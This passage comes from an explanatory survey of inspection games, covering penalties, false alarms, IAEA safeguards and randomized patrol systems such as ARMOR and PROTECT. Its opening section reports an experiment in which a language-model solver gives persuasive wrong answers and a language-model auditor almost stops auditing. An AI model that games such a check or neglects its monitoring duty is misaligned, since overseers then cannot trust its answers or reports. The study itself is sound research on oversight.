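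The equilibrium rate of auditing is again g/f, the solver's gain from a persuasive wrong answer divided by its loss from getting caught. The rate of wrong answers depends instead on the auditor's losses and rewards. If the auditor loses h for a false accusation, this rate is (k + h)/(r + h), which is k/r when h is zero. Agarwal and colleagues point out that learning models will not reliably settle into this equilibrium, so they change the rewards during training. A controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, trains the solver and then the auditor with it, measures the result and picks again, 80 times in all.

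Both models began as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On 200 held-out problems with eight attempts each, the share of attempts that gave a wrong answer fell from 61.9% to 28.6% under changing rewards. It ended at 59.8% and 60.8% under two fixed sets of rewards, and at 62.2% when the solver trained alone.

Under one of the fixed sets, the auditor declined to audit 99.7% of the time at a checkpoint partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct answers had become so common in training that it had too little reason to inspect. This does not quite match Tsebelis's result, because the solver was still wrong more than half the time on the held-out problems, and an inspector in the simple game would have started inspecting again. Under these rewards, auditing may never have been worth the risk for a small model. The auditor earned 1 for exposing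 a bug, lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, and lost nothing by declining to check faulty code.

With changing rewards, the solver improved largely because it learned when to decline. When the researchers forced it to answer the held-out problems it would have declined, 86% of those answers failed, compared with 58% over all problems. On 400 tasks from another benchmark, it gave wrong answers 57% of the time, compared with 84% under one of the fixed reward sets, but it solved fewer tasks in total.

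The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of heavier penalties. One of the eight reward sets raised the solver's penalty for a caught error from 1 to 1.8, and another lowered it to 0.4. The controller's final estimates were slightly higher for the lighter penalty, at 0.278 against 0.263 on a scale where a correct answer scores 1 and an undetected wrong answer scores −1. Each method also had only one training run.

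Agarwal and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they have not tested. A judge outside the game would review every answer the auditor flags, plus a random share of the others. Inspection theorists would recognize this as commitment. The auditor could no longer rule out a review by staying silent, and the judge could penalize it for errors that the random reviews uncovered.

### How heavy a penalty can be

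Even a committed inspector cannot replace inspections with penalties indefinitely, because a fine cannot take more than the inspectee has. If a company with 5 million euros could gain 1 million by a violation, the detection probability must be at least 20% to deter it, however high the legal maximum fine. Prison can deter people who have no money, but it is expensive. Becker put American spending on probation, parole and institutions at about $1 billion a year in the 1960s. The choice between fines and imprisonment is one of the basic questions in Polinsky and Shavell's survey, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005).

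A court that fines a state cannot be sure of collecting. The penalty for breaking a treaty is whatever other governments decide to do, such as cutting off trade, which usually hurts them too. Suppose a state would gain 4 from a violation and lose 20 from the threatened sanctions, but it sees only a 30% chance that other governments would impose them after detecting the violation. Its expected loss from detection is then 6, and the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 20% to 67%. Threatening harsher sanctions does not help if it makes governments less willing to impose them.

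Courts can have the same difficulty. Becker notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe, and that in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England the death penalty applied to many lesser crimes but was seldom carried out. If doubling a sanction from 10 to 20 cuts the chance that a caught violator is convicted from 90% to 40%, the violator's expected loss once caught falls from 9 to 8.

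In an international agreement, the inspectee can also refuse to join. Heavy penalties will keep out a state that expects to cheat, and they may keep out an honest one if inspectors sometimes make mistakes. Suppose an honest state's net benefit from membership is 10 units, and it sees a 2% chance of suffering the full sanction by mistake. It will stay out if the sanction exceeds 500 units. A higher detection probability deters cheating without driving honest states away, as long as the extra inspections do not produce more false accusations.

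## False alarms: how many accusations of the innocent deterrence requires

With a given instrument, an inspector usually cannot catch more violations without also accusing more honest inspectees. Most of the checks discussed so far avoid this problem because, like checking whether a passenger has a ticket, they are more clear-cut than measurements.

A reprocessing plant, for example, recovers plutonium from spent fuel, and the amount on its books never quite matches the amount inspectors find. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* puts the usual difference at about 0.5% to 1% of what passes through the plant. A pilot plant that takes in 80 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 800 kg of plutonium, could therefore be 4 to 8 kg short even though nobody has stolen any, and 8 kg is a significant quantity. At a commercial plant ten times the size, the usual difference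 is 40 to 80 kg.

### One alarm level, two errors

The inspector chooses an alarm level and accuses the operator if the shortfall exceeds it. The false alarm probability, α, is the chance that an honest operator's shortfall exceeds this level, and the non-detection probability, β, is the chance that a violator's shortfall stays below it.

Suppose that measurement errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that a violation raises the shortfall by half a standard deviation, or about half the typical size of an error. At the commercial plant, this would be a theft of roughly 20 to 40 kg. If the inspector sets the alarm level 1.64 standard deviations above zero, α is 5% and the test detects only 12.6% of violations. At 2.33 standard deviations, α falls to 1%, but the detection probability falls to 3.4%.

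Moving the alarm level reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the inspector needs a better instrument or more measurements. If the violation raised the shortfall by two standard deviations, the same alarm levels would detect 64% and 37% of violations.

Statisticians choose a false-alarm probability, α, for every test, and by convention often set it at 5% or 1%. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, point out that in an inspection game the inspectee decides whether there is a violation to find, so the choice of α also affects how often violations occur.

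### Why false alarms weaken deterrence

Let f be what a false alarm costs the inspectee. (In the dispute over penalties, the same letter stood for the whole sanction.) An inspectee that complies now loses fα on average instead of nothing. A violation is worth gβ − b(1 − β), where g is the gain and b the penalty. The inspectee therefore complies if

β ≤ (b − fα)/(b + g),

or, in terms of the detection probability P = 1 − β, if

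P ≥ (g + fα)/(g + b).

Without false alarms, this is the ordinary deterrence threshold. False alarms raise it because an inspectee who complies may be punished anyway. With g = 1, b = 4 and f = 0.5, the detection probability needed for deterrence is 20% if there are no false alarms and 21% if α is 10%. If an innocent inspectee suffered the whole penalty, so that f = 4, it would be 28% at the same α.

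An innocent inspectee can lose less than a guilty one only if somebody finds out the truth after the alarm. Rothenstein and Zamir assume that a further detailed investigation reveals it, and Avenhaus and Krieger also assume that false alarms are always cleared up. In that case, f is what an innocent inspectee loses by going through an investigation.

Under this assumption, even an instrument that cannot detect violations can deter them. Suppose it raises alarms at random, 23% of the time, whether or not there is a violation. With f = 0.5 and b = 4, it would still deter, because the alarms select people at random for investigation, as in random inspection, and the investigation finds the violators. If every alarm instead led straight to the full penalty, no alarm rate below 100% would deter anyone, since compliers would suffer the penalty as often as violators.

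A false alarm can also give the inspectee information. In Rothenstein and Zamir's model, the inspector makes one hidden visit a year, and the inspectee learns of it only if it raises an alarm. If a false alarm occurs before the inspectee has violated, the inspectee knows that the visit is over and violates at once. If the visit never misses a violation, their formula gives an expected delay before discovery of 134 days without false alarms, 137 days if the false alarm probability α is 10%, and 152 days if α is 50%. If every visit raised an alarm, the delay would be 183 days, the same as for a visit that the inspectee can see.

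False alarms also narrow the range of fixed dates that deter a violation. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 0.6 times the annual gain, a visit on any announced date between day 146 and day 219 was a deterrent. If α is 10% and a false alarm reduces the inspectee's payoff by half the annual gain, the last such date becomes day 201 under Avenhaus and Krieger's condition. Violating on 1 January removes the risk of a false alarm at the visit, so the visit has to come earlier to deter it.

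### Announcing how readily to accuse

Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir analyzed false alarms and inspector leadership in 1991. Avenhaus restates the result for a single test. The inspector loses nothing by inspecting, but loses *h* from a false alarm, *a* from a detected violation and *c* from an undetected one.

If the inspectee complies, an inspection can only do harm, since it costs the inspector hα on average. The inspector therefore prefers not to inspect, and the inspectee then prefers to violate. So there is no equilibrium of full compliance without commitment, even though inspections are free. If the test is good enough to deter when the inspector always uses it, both sides randomize, and the inspectee violates with probability

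q = hα/(hα + (c − a)(1 − β)).

In the weak test, a violation shifts the reading by half a standard deviation. With this test, if g = 1, b = 4, f = 0.5, h = 1, a = 2, c = 10 and α is 15%, the inspector uses the test 71% of the time, the inspectee violates 6% of the time, and the inspector loses 0.6 on average.

With commitment, the inspector undertakes to test every time and announces its false alarm probability α, which fixes the alarm level. If α is very low, the inspectee violates because it is unlikely to be caught. As α rises, β falls, until at some value α₀ the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating. The inspector loses a(1 − β) + cβ below α₀, where the inspectee violates, and hα above it, where the inspectee complies. Raising α beyond α₀ only adds false alarms, so the inspector announces α₀, and the inspectee complies there for the same reason as at the threshold in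 Maschler's game.

For the weak test with b = 4, α₀ is about 9.5%, the alarm level is 1.31 standard deviations, and the detection probability is 21%. The inspector's average loss is 0.095, but it would be about 8.3 if the inspector announced a slightly lower α and the inspectee violated. A heavier penalty deters at a lower detection probability, so the inspector can raise fewer false alarms. With b = 8, a detection probability of 11.4% is enough, and α₀ falls to about 4.4%.

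The next table gives α₀ for better instruments and other penalties, again with g = 1 and f = 0.5.

| Shift caused by a violation | b = 1 | b = 4 | b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 40% | 9.5% | 4.4% |
| 1 standard deviation | 19% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.06% |

Doubling the penalty b from 4 to 8 reduces false alarms by about half with the weakest instrument, but an instrument twice as precise reduces them by almost two-thirds. Heavier penalties are also less attractive if they fall on the innocent. If a false alarm brings the whole penalty, the false-alarm rate α₀ for the weakest instrument is 19% with b = 4 and 8% with b = 8. An honest inspectee then loses an average of about 0.75 per test with the lighter penalty and 0.64 with the heavier one, which in both cases is most of what a successful violation would bring.

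The conventional values of α can be too low or too high. With the weak test, an α of 5% deters only if the penalty is at least 7 times the gain, and an α of 1% only if it is about 29 times the gain. But with a shift of two standard deviations and b = 4, an α of 5% would accuse over 20 times as many innocent inspectees as necessary. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the false alarm probability proposed by the agency's advisers in 1977 was a guideline for planning and evaluation, so it did not oblige inspectors to use one value everywhere.

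Avenhaus and Krieger admit that nobody has yet used α₀ in practice, since the inspector would have to know both sides' payoffs. They also find cases where more false alarms do not help. In their model, a violation brings a steady gain until discovery, and the inspector has one hidden visit before the year-end inspection. Suppose the penalty is 6, a false alarm costs the inspectee 1.5, and a violation shifts the reading by 1.5 standard deviations. Their formulas then give the following results:

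- If the gain is 9 a year, an α of 4.3% is enough to deter.
- If it is 12, the inspector needs 19%.
- If it is 14, only values between about 49% and 87% deter.
- If it is 15, no value does.

Once the visit detects nearly every violation already under way, raising the false-alarm probability α further barely improves detection, but compliant inspectees are punished more often. In the last two cases, the inspector needs more visits or a heavier penalty.

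### Many tests of the same inspectee

An honest inspectee that takes the same test every month has many chances to fail it. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, consider an inspector that announces a whole series of tests in advance. The probability of at least one false alarm in n tests is

α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₙ),

and the probability that a violation escapes them all is β = β₁β₂ … βₙ. If it makes no difference to either side when an alarm comes, only these two overall probabilities matter. The best overall α then satisfies the same equation as for a single test, (b + g)β + fα = b.

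Twelve monthly tests with an α of 5% each give an honest inspectee a 46% chance of at least one false alarm during the year. To hold that chance to 5%, the inspector would have to set α at 0.43% for each test.

Avenhaus and Okada observe that an inspector who gains nothing from early detection need not raise an alarm until the last test, when it has the most information. Suppose a violation raises all twelve monthly readings by half a standard deviation, and b = 4. An inspector that tests each month's reading against the same alarm threshold needs an overall α of about 5.9% to deter. If it adds up the readings and decides once, in December, it needs only 0.5%. The twelve shifts add up to 6 times the standard deviation of one reading, but the standard deviation of the sum is only √12, or about 3.5, times as large as that of one reading, because random errors partly cancel. A violation therefore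 shifts the total by about 1.7 of the total's standard deviations.

Waiting until December is no use if the inspectee can finish a weapon by June. For cases where delay matters, Avenhaus and Okada show that, under some further assumptions, the inspector can judge its procedure by two average run lengths. A run length is the number of tests until an alarm, and it is averaged separately for an inspectee that complies and one that violates. For the weak test with an α of 5%, the average is 20 tests under compliance and 8 under violation.

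### Twenty false accusations a year

If inspectors visit each of 100 sites four times a year with an α of 5%, and every site complies, they make 20 false accusations a year on average. Some sites are accused more than once, so about 18 or 19 sites face an accusation in a typical year. Over five years, an honest site has a 64% chance of being accused at least once.

Successful deterrence makes the inspector's record look worse, because a larger share of its alarms are false. Suppose 5 of the 400 inspections are at sites with violations, and the test detects 80% of violations. The inspector then raises 4 justified alarms and about 20 false ones. If nobody violates, every alarm is false. At α₀, the inspector has every reason to think that the accused have complied, but it must keep treating alarms as it announced, because violations would otherwise become safe.

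Inspectors can avoid most of these accusations by repeating the test after every alarm and accusing the inspectee only if the second test also raises an alarm. If the errors are independent, the false alarm probability falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which means one false accusation a year instead of 20. But the probability of detecting a violation also falls, from 80% to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

Whether adding the second stage is worthwhile depends on the penalty. If the inspectee's loss from a false alarm is half the gain from a violation, one test deters when the penalty is at least 0.28 times the gain, and two tests deter when it is at least 0.56 times. Between these values, adding the second stage would end deterrence. Above 0.56, the inspectee complies either way, and 20 additional tests a year prevent 19 false accusations. The second stage is then worthwhile if a test costs less than 95%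 as much as a false accusation.

The second stage does not strengthen deterrence in this example. It would do so only if the inspectee's loss from a false accusation were more than three times the sum of the gain and the penalty, so that the reduction in false alarms mattered more to the inspectee than the drop in detection. Even if an innocent inspectee received the full penalty, its loss would be too small.

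The inspectors can recover the lost detection by lowering the alarm threshold at both stages. If the errors are normal and each test has an α of 10.8%, each detects 89% of violations, and joint detection returns to 80%. The inspectors then make about 5 false accusations a year instead of 20, and run 43 second tests. Making the single test stricter works much less well. With an α of 0.25%, it would produce one false accusation a year, the same as the original two-stage procedure, but detect only 37% of violations, compared with 64% for that procedure.

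All these figures hold only if errors are independent. Suppose that half of the 20 false alarms come from a lasting peculiarity of a site, such as a pipe that traps material where the instrument cannot measure it. A second reading with the same instrument will repeat all ten of those and 5% of the other ten, leaving 10.5 false accusations a year instead of one. The inspectors should therefore use a different method for the second test, even if it is somewhat less precise.

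### Investigations and unsettled findings

The cost f can be much larger than the trouble of answering questions. An investigation may expose secrets unrelated to the rule, which was the Soviet objection to test-ban inspectors. Under the additional protocol of 1997, a state can ask the IAEA for managed access, which protects commercial or proliferation-sensitive information but must still let the agency resolve the question that brought it there. Managed access lowers f, but it also makes the investigation less reliable if the host hides too much.

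An investigation may also stop work. If each alarm closes a plant for two weeks, an honest plant inspected four times a year with an α of 5% loses an average of 2.8 days of production a year. With a second test before any closure, the average loss is between three and four hours. If such losses lead an honest inspectee to leave the regime, the inspector loses access to the site.

Officials who have seen many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. If they follow up only half of the alarms from the test that detects 80% of violations, the effective detection probability falls to 40%, and the penalty needed for deterrence rises from 0.28 to about 1.5 times the gain. False alarms can therefore weaken deterrence more than the term fα in the formula suggests.

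In arms control, inspectors rarely treat an ambiguous finding as proof. The IAEA's glossary describes a series of steps. If the agency considers a state's information and explanations inadequate, the two sides consult, and the agency may then make a special inspection with wider access. Under the additional protocol, it can also visit a location to resolve an inconsistency in the state's declarations, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. These steps work like a second test, except that the inspectee takes part and can supply an innocent explanation.

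A violator can use the same steps to gain time. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* criticizes the agency for being reluctant to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations. It reports that some anomalies at plutonium plants in Japan and Europe went unresolved for years or even decades. These delays do not show that anyone stole plutonium, and they may have spared honest operators a false accusation. But the agency estimates that a state that has prepared everything else could turn plutonium compounds into bomb components in one to three weeks. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that even a month is too short for the agency's staff to report to its governing board and the board to report to the Security Council.

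Suppose a test detects 80% of violations, but only 30% of the resulting investigations finish before the weapon is ready. The probability of detection in time is then 24%, and to deter a violation the penalty must be more than three times the gain instead of a quarter of it. A treaty could set a deadline for each step and treat a refusal to answer as a violation. That would stop a violator from prolonging the investigation, but it would also penalize an honest state that refused in order to protect a secret.

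## Which site to inspect: security games from 2006 on

An inspector with more sites than teams also has to decide where to send the teams. The sites are usually worth different amounts to a violator. By watching for months, the violator can learn how often the inspector visits each site, but not where the teams will go on a given day.

Computer scientists call this problem a security game. They call the inspector the defender and the violator the attacker, because the violator is typically a terrorist. As in Maschler's game, the inspector commits to the probability of inspecting each site before the violator chooses.

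### One team and three sites

Let gᵢ be the gain at site i, b the penalty as before, and cᵢ the coverage of the site, which is the probability that a team is there. (The letter c no longer stands for the inspector's loss.) We assume that a team always detects a violation at the site it visits. Violating at site i is then worth

(1 − cᵢ)gᵢ − cᵢb.

The violator picks the site where this is highest. Call the highest value u. If another covered site is worth less than u, the inspector can move some coverage from there to the violator's favourite and so lower u. It can go on doing this until every covered site is worth exactly u, which means that

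cᵢ = (gᵢ − u)/(gᵢ + b).

A site with a gain below u needs no coverage, because the violator would not choose it. If u is zero, the formula gives each site's deterrence threshold. An inspector dividing checks among the strata of one plant equalizes the violator's prospects in much the same way.

Suppose that three sites have gains of 10, 6 and 2, the penalty is 10, and there is one team. The coverages must add up to 1:

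(10 − u)/20 + (6 − u)/16 + (2 − u)/12 = 1.

This gives u = 0.21 and coverages of about 0.49, 0.36 and 0.15. The next table compares this plan with some simpler ones.

| Plan | Gain of 10 | Gain of 6 | Gain of 2 | Violator's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| Two richest sites only | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 2.0 |
| In proportion to gain | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
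| Equalizing | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The three deterrence thresholds add up to 1.04, so about 4% more inspection capacity would deter violations at every site. A second team working one day in 24 would be enough, and so would raising the penalty from 10 to 10.7.

The team still visits the least valuable site about one day in seven. If it never went there, the violator could take the gain of 2 without risk, more than nine times what the equalizing plan allows. The inspector should ignore this site only if it has less than 0.65 of a team, the capacity needed to cover the two richer sites at 0.40 and 0.25 and so make each worth 2 to the violator. Any capacity beyond that should be shared among all three sites.

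Richer sites need more coverage here because the penalty is the same everywhere. If the penalty were proportional to each site's gain, all sites would have the same coverage threshold. Similarly, in von Stengel's model, the inspector can use the same odds for every theft in a series when penalties are proportional to gains.

### The method of 2006

In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a general method for finding the best odds to commit to. For each site, the inspector finds the coverage that would suit it best if the violator chose that site, considering only coverages under which the violator does at least as well there as anywhere else. The inspector then uses the best of these solutions. Each step is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, Conitzer and Korzhyk merge these programs into one.

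In the example, all three steps produce the equalizing coverage, because the violator would not choose a site with more coverage than that. The steps differ only in the inspector's loss. Suppose the inspector loses 10 from an undetected violation at the richest site, 6 at the middle one and 2 at the poorest, and nothing from a detected violation. The inspector's average loss is then 5.1 if the violator chooses the richest site, 3.8 for the middle one and 1.7 for the poorest.

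The method selects the poorest site, on the assumption that a violator who is indifferent between sites will choose the one that suits the inspector. The inspector can induce this choice by covering that site very slightly less and the others slightly more. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) warns that the assumption can be too optimistic. For instance, if two factories are worth the same to the violator and a team always visits both on one trip, the inspector cannot make one slightly more tempting than the other.

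The violator may also act without having watched the inspector. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) prove in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that if teams may skip any of the stops on their routes, the best coverage to announce is also an equilibrium strategy against a violator who cannot see it. The inspector then doesn't need to know whether anyone is watching. The condition on routes always holds when each team visits only one site.

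### From coverage to schedules

With one team, the inspector can draw a random number between 0 and 1 each morning. In the example, the team goes to the richest site if the number is below 0.49, to the middle one if it is between 0.49 and 0.85, and to the poorest otherwise.

An inspector with two teams must avoid sending both to the same site. Suppose that four sites have coverages of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The inspector can lay these end to end as segments of a line of length 2, draw a random point in the first half, and send one team to the site at that point and the other to the site 1 further along. If the point is at 0.7, the teams go to the first and third sites. No segment is longer than 1, so the teams never go to the same site, and each site gets its planned coverage.

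*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) proves that a suitable random draw always exists if any team can go to any site. An inspector with 10 teams and 100 sites therefore needs to calculate only 100 coverages, one for each site, instead of a probability for each of the roughly 17 trillion ways to assign the teams.

Travel makes the problem harder because an air marshal who flies out has to fly back. Kiekintveld and colleagues give the example of one team, three sites and two permitted tours, one covering sites 1 and 2 and the other covering sites 2 and 3. The inspector cannot cover sites 1 and 3 half the time each and leave out site 2, because both tours include it. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) gives the general condition that a usable coverage must be a weighted average of feasible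 assignments. The weights are the probabilities with which the inspector draws each assignment.

### Los Angeles airport, the air marshals and the Coast Guard

American security agencies have used these methods since 2007. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes two of the systems. ARMOR chooses which roads into Los Angeles airport have vehicle checkpoints and which of the eight terminals the bomb-sniffing dogs patrol. The airport police have used it since August 2007. IRIS assigns air marshals to international flights, and the Federal Air Marshal Service began using it in a pilot programme in October 2009.

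The agencies' own experts supplied the payoffs. In a test on one week's 2,571 flights, entering the payoffs directly would have taken 10,284 values, four for each flight. With IRIS, the experts instead rate attributes of flights, which took 114 values in the test, and the system calculates the payoffs from those ratings.

Jain and colleagues first compared violations found at the airport's checkpoints before and after ARMOR was introduced. Police detected 4 drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008. But the number of checkpoints also changed, and Jain and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. These counts are also hard to interpret because if ARMOR deterred people from carrying drugs or guns, police would eventually find fewer of them.

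They also ran simulations with the airport's payoffs. Three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR gave the defender an average payoff of 1.11, while six teams sent to terminals with equal probability gave −1.47. This comparison assumes that the experts' payoffs are right and that attackers calculate perfectly.

The old schedules had an obvious weakness, whatever the payoffs. The police had varied their checkpoints by hand but never used the same one two days running, so an attacker who saw today's checkpoint knew that road would have no checkpoint tomorrow.

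Jain and colleagues did not run a long field trial. They would have had to alternate old and new schedules for six months to a year while traffic, politics and the number of attackers stayed constant, and attackers who watched would have responded to the mix of schedules instead of to either one. The air marshals evaluated IRIS themselves and reported that it met their requirements, but disclosed no details.

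The Coast Guard has used a third system, PROTECT, in Boston harbour since April 2011. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) groups nearby targets into nine patrol areas. Each patrol starts and ends at the base, stays within a time limit, and has a set activity for each area it passes through. A longer activity is more likely to stop an attack but leaves time for fewer areas, so the coverage of a target combines the chance that a boat visits it with the chance that the crew stops an attack there.

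Before PROTECT, the Coast Guard ran noticeably few patrols on one day of the week, and this pattern disappeared afterwards. A Coast Guard team playing the attacker judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported more illicit activity, though the Coast Guard had added no boats. However, the crews received better patrol guidance at about the same time, and An and colleagues credit PROTECT and the guidance together. According to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, the Coast Guard extended the system to New York in early 2012 and then decided to use it at Los Angeles and Long Beach.

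None of these evaluations could measure how many attacks the schedules prevented, because major attacks on any one airport or harbour are so rare that a few years without one would be likely under almost any schedule.

Users also found it hard to judge whether a schedule was random. The Coast Guard asked whether PROTECT was broken, because in a 60-day test no patrol had started at 4 in the morning or 4 in the afternoon. When 60 start times are drawn at random from 24 hours, each hour has an 8% chance of never coming up, so on average about two hours will be missing.

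### Violators who do not calculate perfectly

ARMOR and IRIS assume that the attacker always finds the best target. PROTECT instead assumes that better targets are only more likely choices, with the probability of an attack on target i proportional to

e^(λ × the attacker's payoff at i).

If λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to perfect calculation.

This changes the best coverage. In the three-site example, if the violator picks a site at random, the inspector loses 3.5 on average under the equalizing plan, but only 2.7 if the team always stays at the richest site. A violator who calculates would then go to the middle site, and the inspector would lose 6. For an intermediate λ, the best plan is a compromise that covers the most valuable sites more than the equalizing plan does, but still gives the others some coverage.

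An and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.5 to 4, a range suggested by Coast Guard experts, and chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result over that range. They consider the choice of λ unsettled. When patrols did not go as planned in their simulations, the schedule based on 1.5 also held up better than the one designed for an attacker who calculates perfectly. The equalizing plan is sensitive to such deviations because it leaves many sites equally attractive. If coverage of the middle site in the example dropped from 0.36 to 0.26, the violator's best payoff would rise from 0.21 to 1.8. But the simulated attackers all behaved as PROTECT's formula assumes, with different values of λ, so the simulations do not test the formula.

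### Gains that the inspector does not know

Mistakes about the violator's gains can do as much harm as missed patrols. If the middle site is worth 8 to the violator instead of the assumed 6, a violation there has a payoff of 1.5 under the equalizing plan.

ARMOR handles this by allowing several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability, such as a 20% chance of a well-financed group and an 80% chance of an amateur. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the known methods for finding the best commitment against several types are practical only for small games. A simpler precaution is to plan for higher gains than estimated. Planning for every gain to be 25% higher raises the number of teams needed to deter violations at all three sites from 1.04 to 1.18, a fairly small increase.

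An inspector might also try to learn the gains by watching what violators do. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* analyzes violators who exploit this by imitating a type with different preferences, for example by showing interest in a site they don't want. The inspector can quickly compute the best policy for each type if violators don't deceive, but if they do, no efficient method can come close to the best policy in every case, assuming the computer science conjecture that P ≠ NP is true.

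### Sampling by suspicion

In the games described so far, the inspector knows something about the sites but nothing about who is guilty. Customs officers and airport screeners often have some information about who is guilty, and use it to check some people or containers more than others.

Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, assume that exactly one item in a population is guilty, and that it is item i with known probability pᵢ. The inspector draws items at random with replacement, choosing item i with probability qᵢ each time. Finding item i takes 1/qᵢ draws on average, so the average number of draws needed to find the guilty item is the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ over all items. This is lowest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ.

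Suppose that one of 100 containers is guilty. Ten suspicious ones each have a 5% chance of being the guilty one, and the other ninety share the remaining 50% equally. Each suspicious container is then nine times as likely to be guilty as an ordinary one, but the inspector should draw it only three times as often, which finds the guilty container in 80 draws on average. Drawing in direct proportion to suspicion takes 100, the same as ignoring suspicion, because the inspector rechecks the same innocent containers too often. If the inspector can avoid repeats, it should check the most suspicious containers first, and will need 30.5 checks on average.

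The physicist William Press had reached the square-root rule earlier and extended his analysis to networks of airports with a limited number of checks. According to Hoogstrate and Klaassen, Xiao-Li Meng showed that some of Press's formulas for this case allowed probabilities above 1. Meng also argued that with a limited number of checks, the inspector should minimize the chance that the guilty person gets through rather than the average number of checks. In the example, an inspector with ten checks would do best on this measure by opening the ten suspicious containers, which succeeds half the time.

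All of this assumes that suspicion is fixed, but a smuggler who knows that inspectors open only suspicious containers will use an ordinary-looking one. In a security game, suspicion therefore matters only to the extent that avoiding it costs the smuggler something. Suppose that smuggling gains 10, the penalty is 10, and making a container look ordinary costs 2. The smuggler is indifferent between the two kinds of container if inspectors open the suspicious kind 10 percentage points more often. With ten checks for the 100 containers, they should open 19% of the suspicious ones and 9% of the others. The smuggler then expects 6.2 either way, compared with 8 if inspectors opened only suspicious containers.

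Hoogstrate and Klaassen also require that every item that might be guilty keeps some chance of inspection, though for a different reason. Without this requirement, their search might never end.

### Several violations at once

A violator with enough people can act at several sites on the same day. Korzhyk and colleagues find that the best coverage to announce is then often no longer an equilibrium strategy against a violator who cannot see it, so the inspector needs to know whether the violator can. The calculations also grow, because there are more than 75 million ways to choose 5 sites out of 100, too many to examine one at a time. *Additive Security Games* (2022) looks for faster methods under the common assumption that the value of attacking several sites is the sum of their separate values.

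The inspector should plan differently if each site has its own potential violator, such as the owner of a factory. With the equalizing coverage in the example, violating is worth 0.21 at every site, so all three owners would violate. The inspector does better to cover the two richest sites just above their thresholds of 0.5 and 0.375 and leave the rest for the poorest, so that only the poorest site's owner violates. As before, an extra 1/24 of a team would deter all three.

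In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study many inspectees at once, such as applicants for welfare benefits who may claim more than they are due. The agency announces an audit rate for each type of claim. Its near-optimal rates follow almost the same equalizing formula: the payment claimed minus the best payoff from lying, all divided by the penalty. Applicants tell the truth if their honest payment exceeds that payoff and lie if it is lower.

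Maschler's inspectee complies when it is indifferent. Das and colleagues assume the opposite, that indifferent applicants do whatever is worst for the agency. In one of their examples, half the applicants are due 1 and half are due 2, and an audited false claim for 2 costs the applicant 4. At an audit rate of p, an applicant due 1 expects 2 − 4p from lying and gets 1 from an honest claim, so these applicants are indifferent when p is 25%. With the values and audit costs in the example, the agency's payoff per applicant rises towards 1.875 as the audit rate falls towards 25%, but drops to 0.25 at exactly 25%. No rate is therefore best, because the agency can always do slightly better by moving closer to 25% from above. This hardly matters in practice, since a rate of 26% already gives 1.87.

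Das and colleagues prove that the agency gains nothing by looking at the week's claims before setting its rates, provided that each applicant is too small to affect the overall pattern of claims and a further technical condition holds. They also show that heavier penalties and cheaper audits never leave the agency worse off. This agrees with Becker's side of the dispute over penalties, since the agency is committed to its rates.

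### Choosing chemical plants at random

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has to choose inspection sites from thousands of ordinary chemical plants, some of which could also make weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a random selection weighted by fair geographical spread, what the organisation knows about each plant, and proposals from member states.

Only the information about the plant corresponds to the gain gᵢ in a security game. Spreading inspections geographically may take them away from the plants best suited to making weapons, but governments might not accept a scheme that sent most inspectors to a few countries.

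The treaty also limits the number of visits each year. A plant can receive at most two, and a country can receive three plus 5% of the number of plants it has declared, up to 20. The country limit also covers plants that make certain listed industrial chemicals, such as phosgene. The next table shows how these limits affect coverage, assuming that no plant gets a second visit and every visit would detect a violation.

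| Declared plants | Most visits a year | Average coverage | Penalty needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 49 |

A government planning to make weapons in one of its plants is therefore least likely to be caught if its country has a large chemical industry, unless the inspectors can tell which plants are suitable. The organisation must also give at least 120 hours' notice of an inspection. That may be long enough to flush out a reactor, but probably not to replace special equipment, so inspections are more likely to deter production that needs such equipment.

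## What field evidence shows about inspection, 2007 to the present

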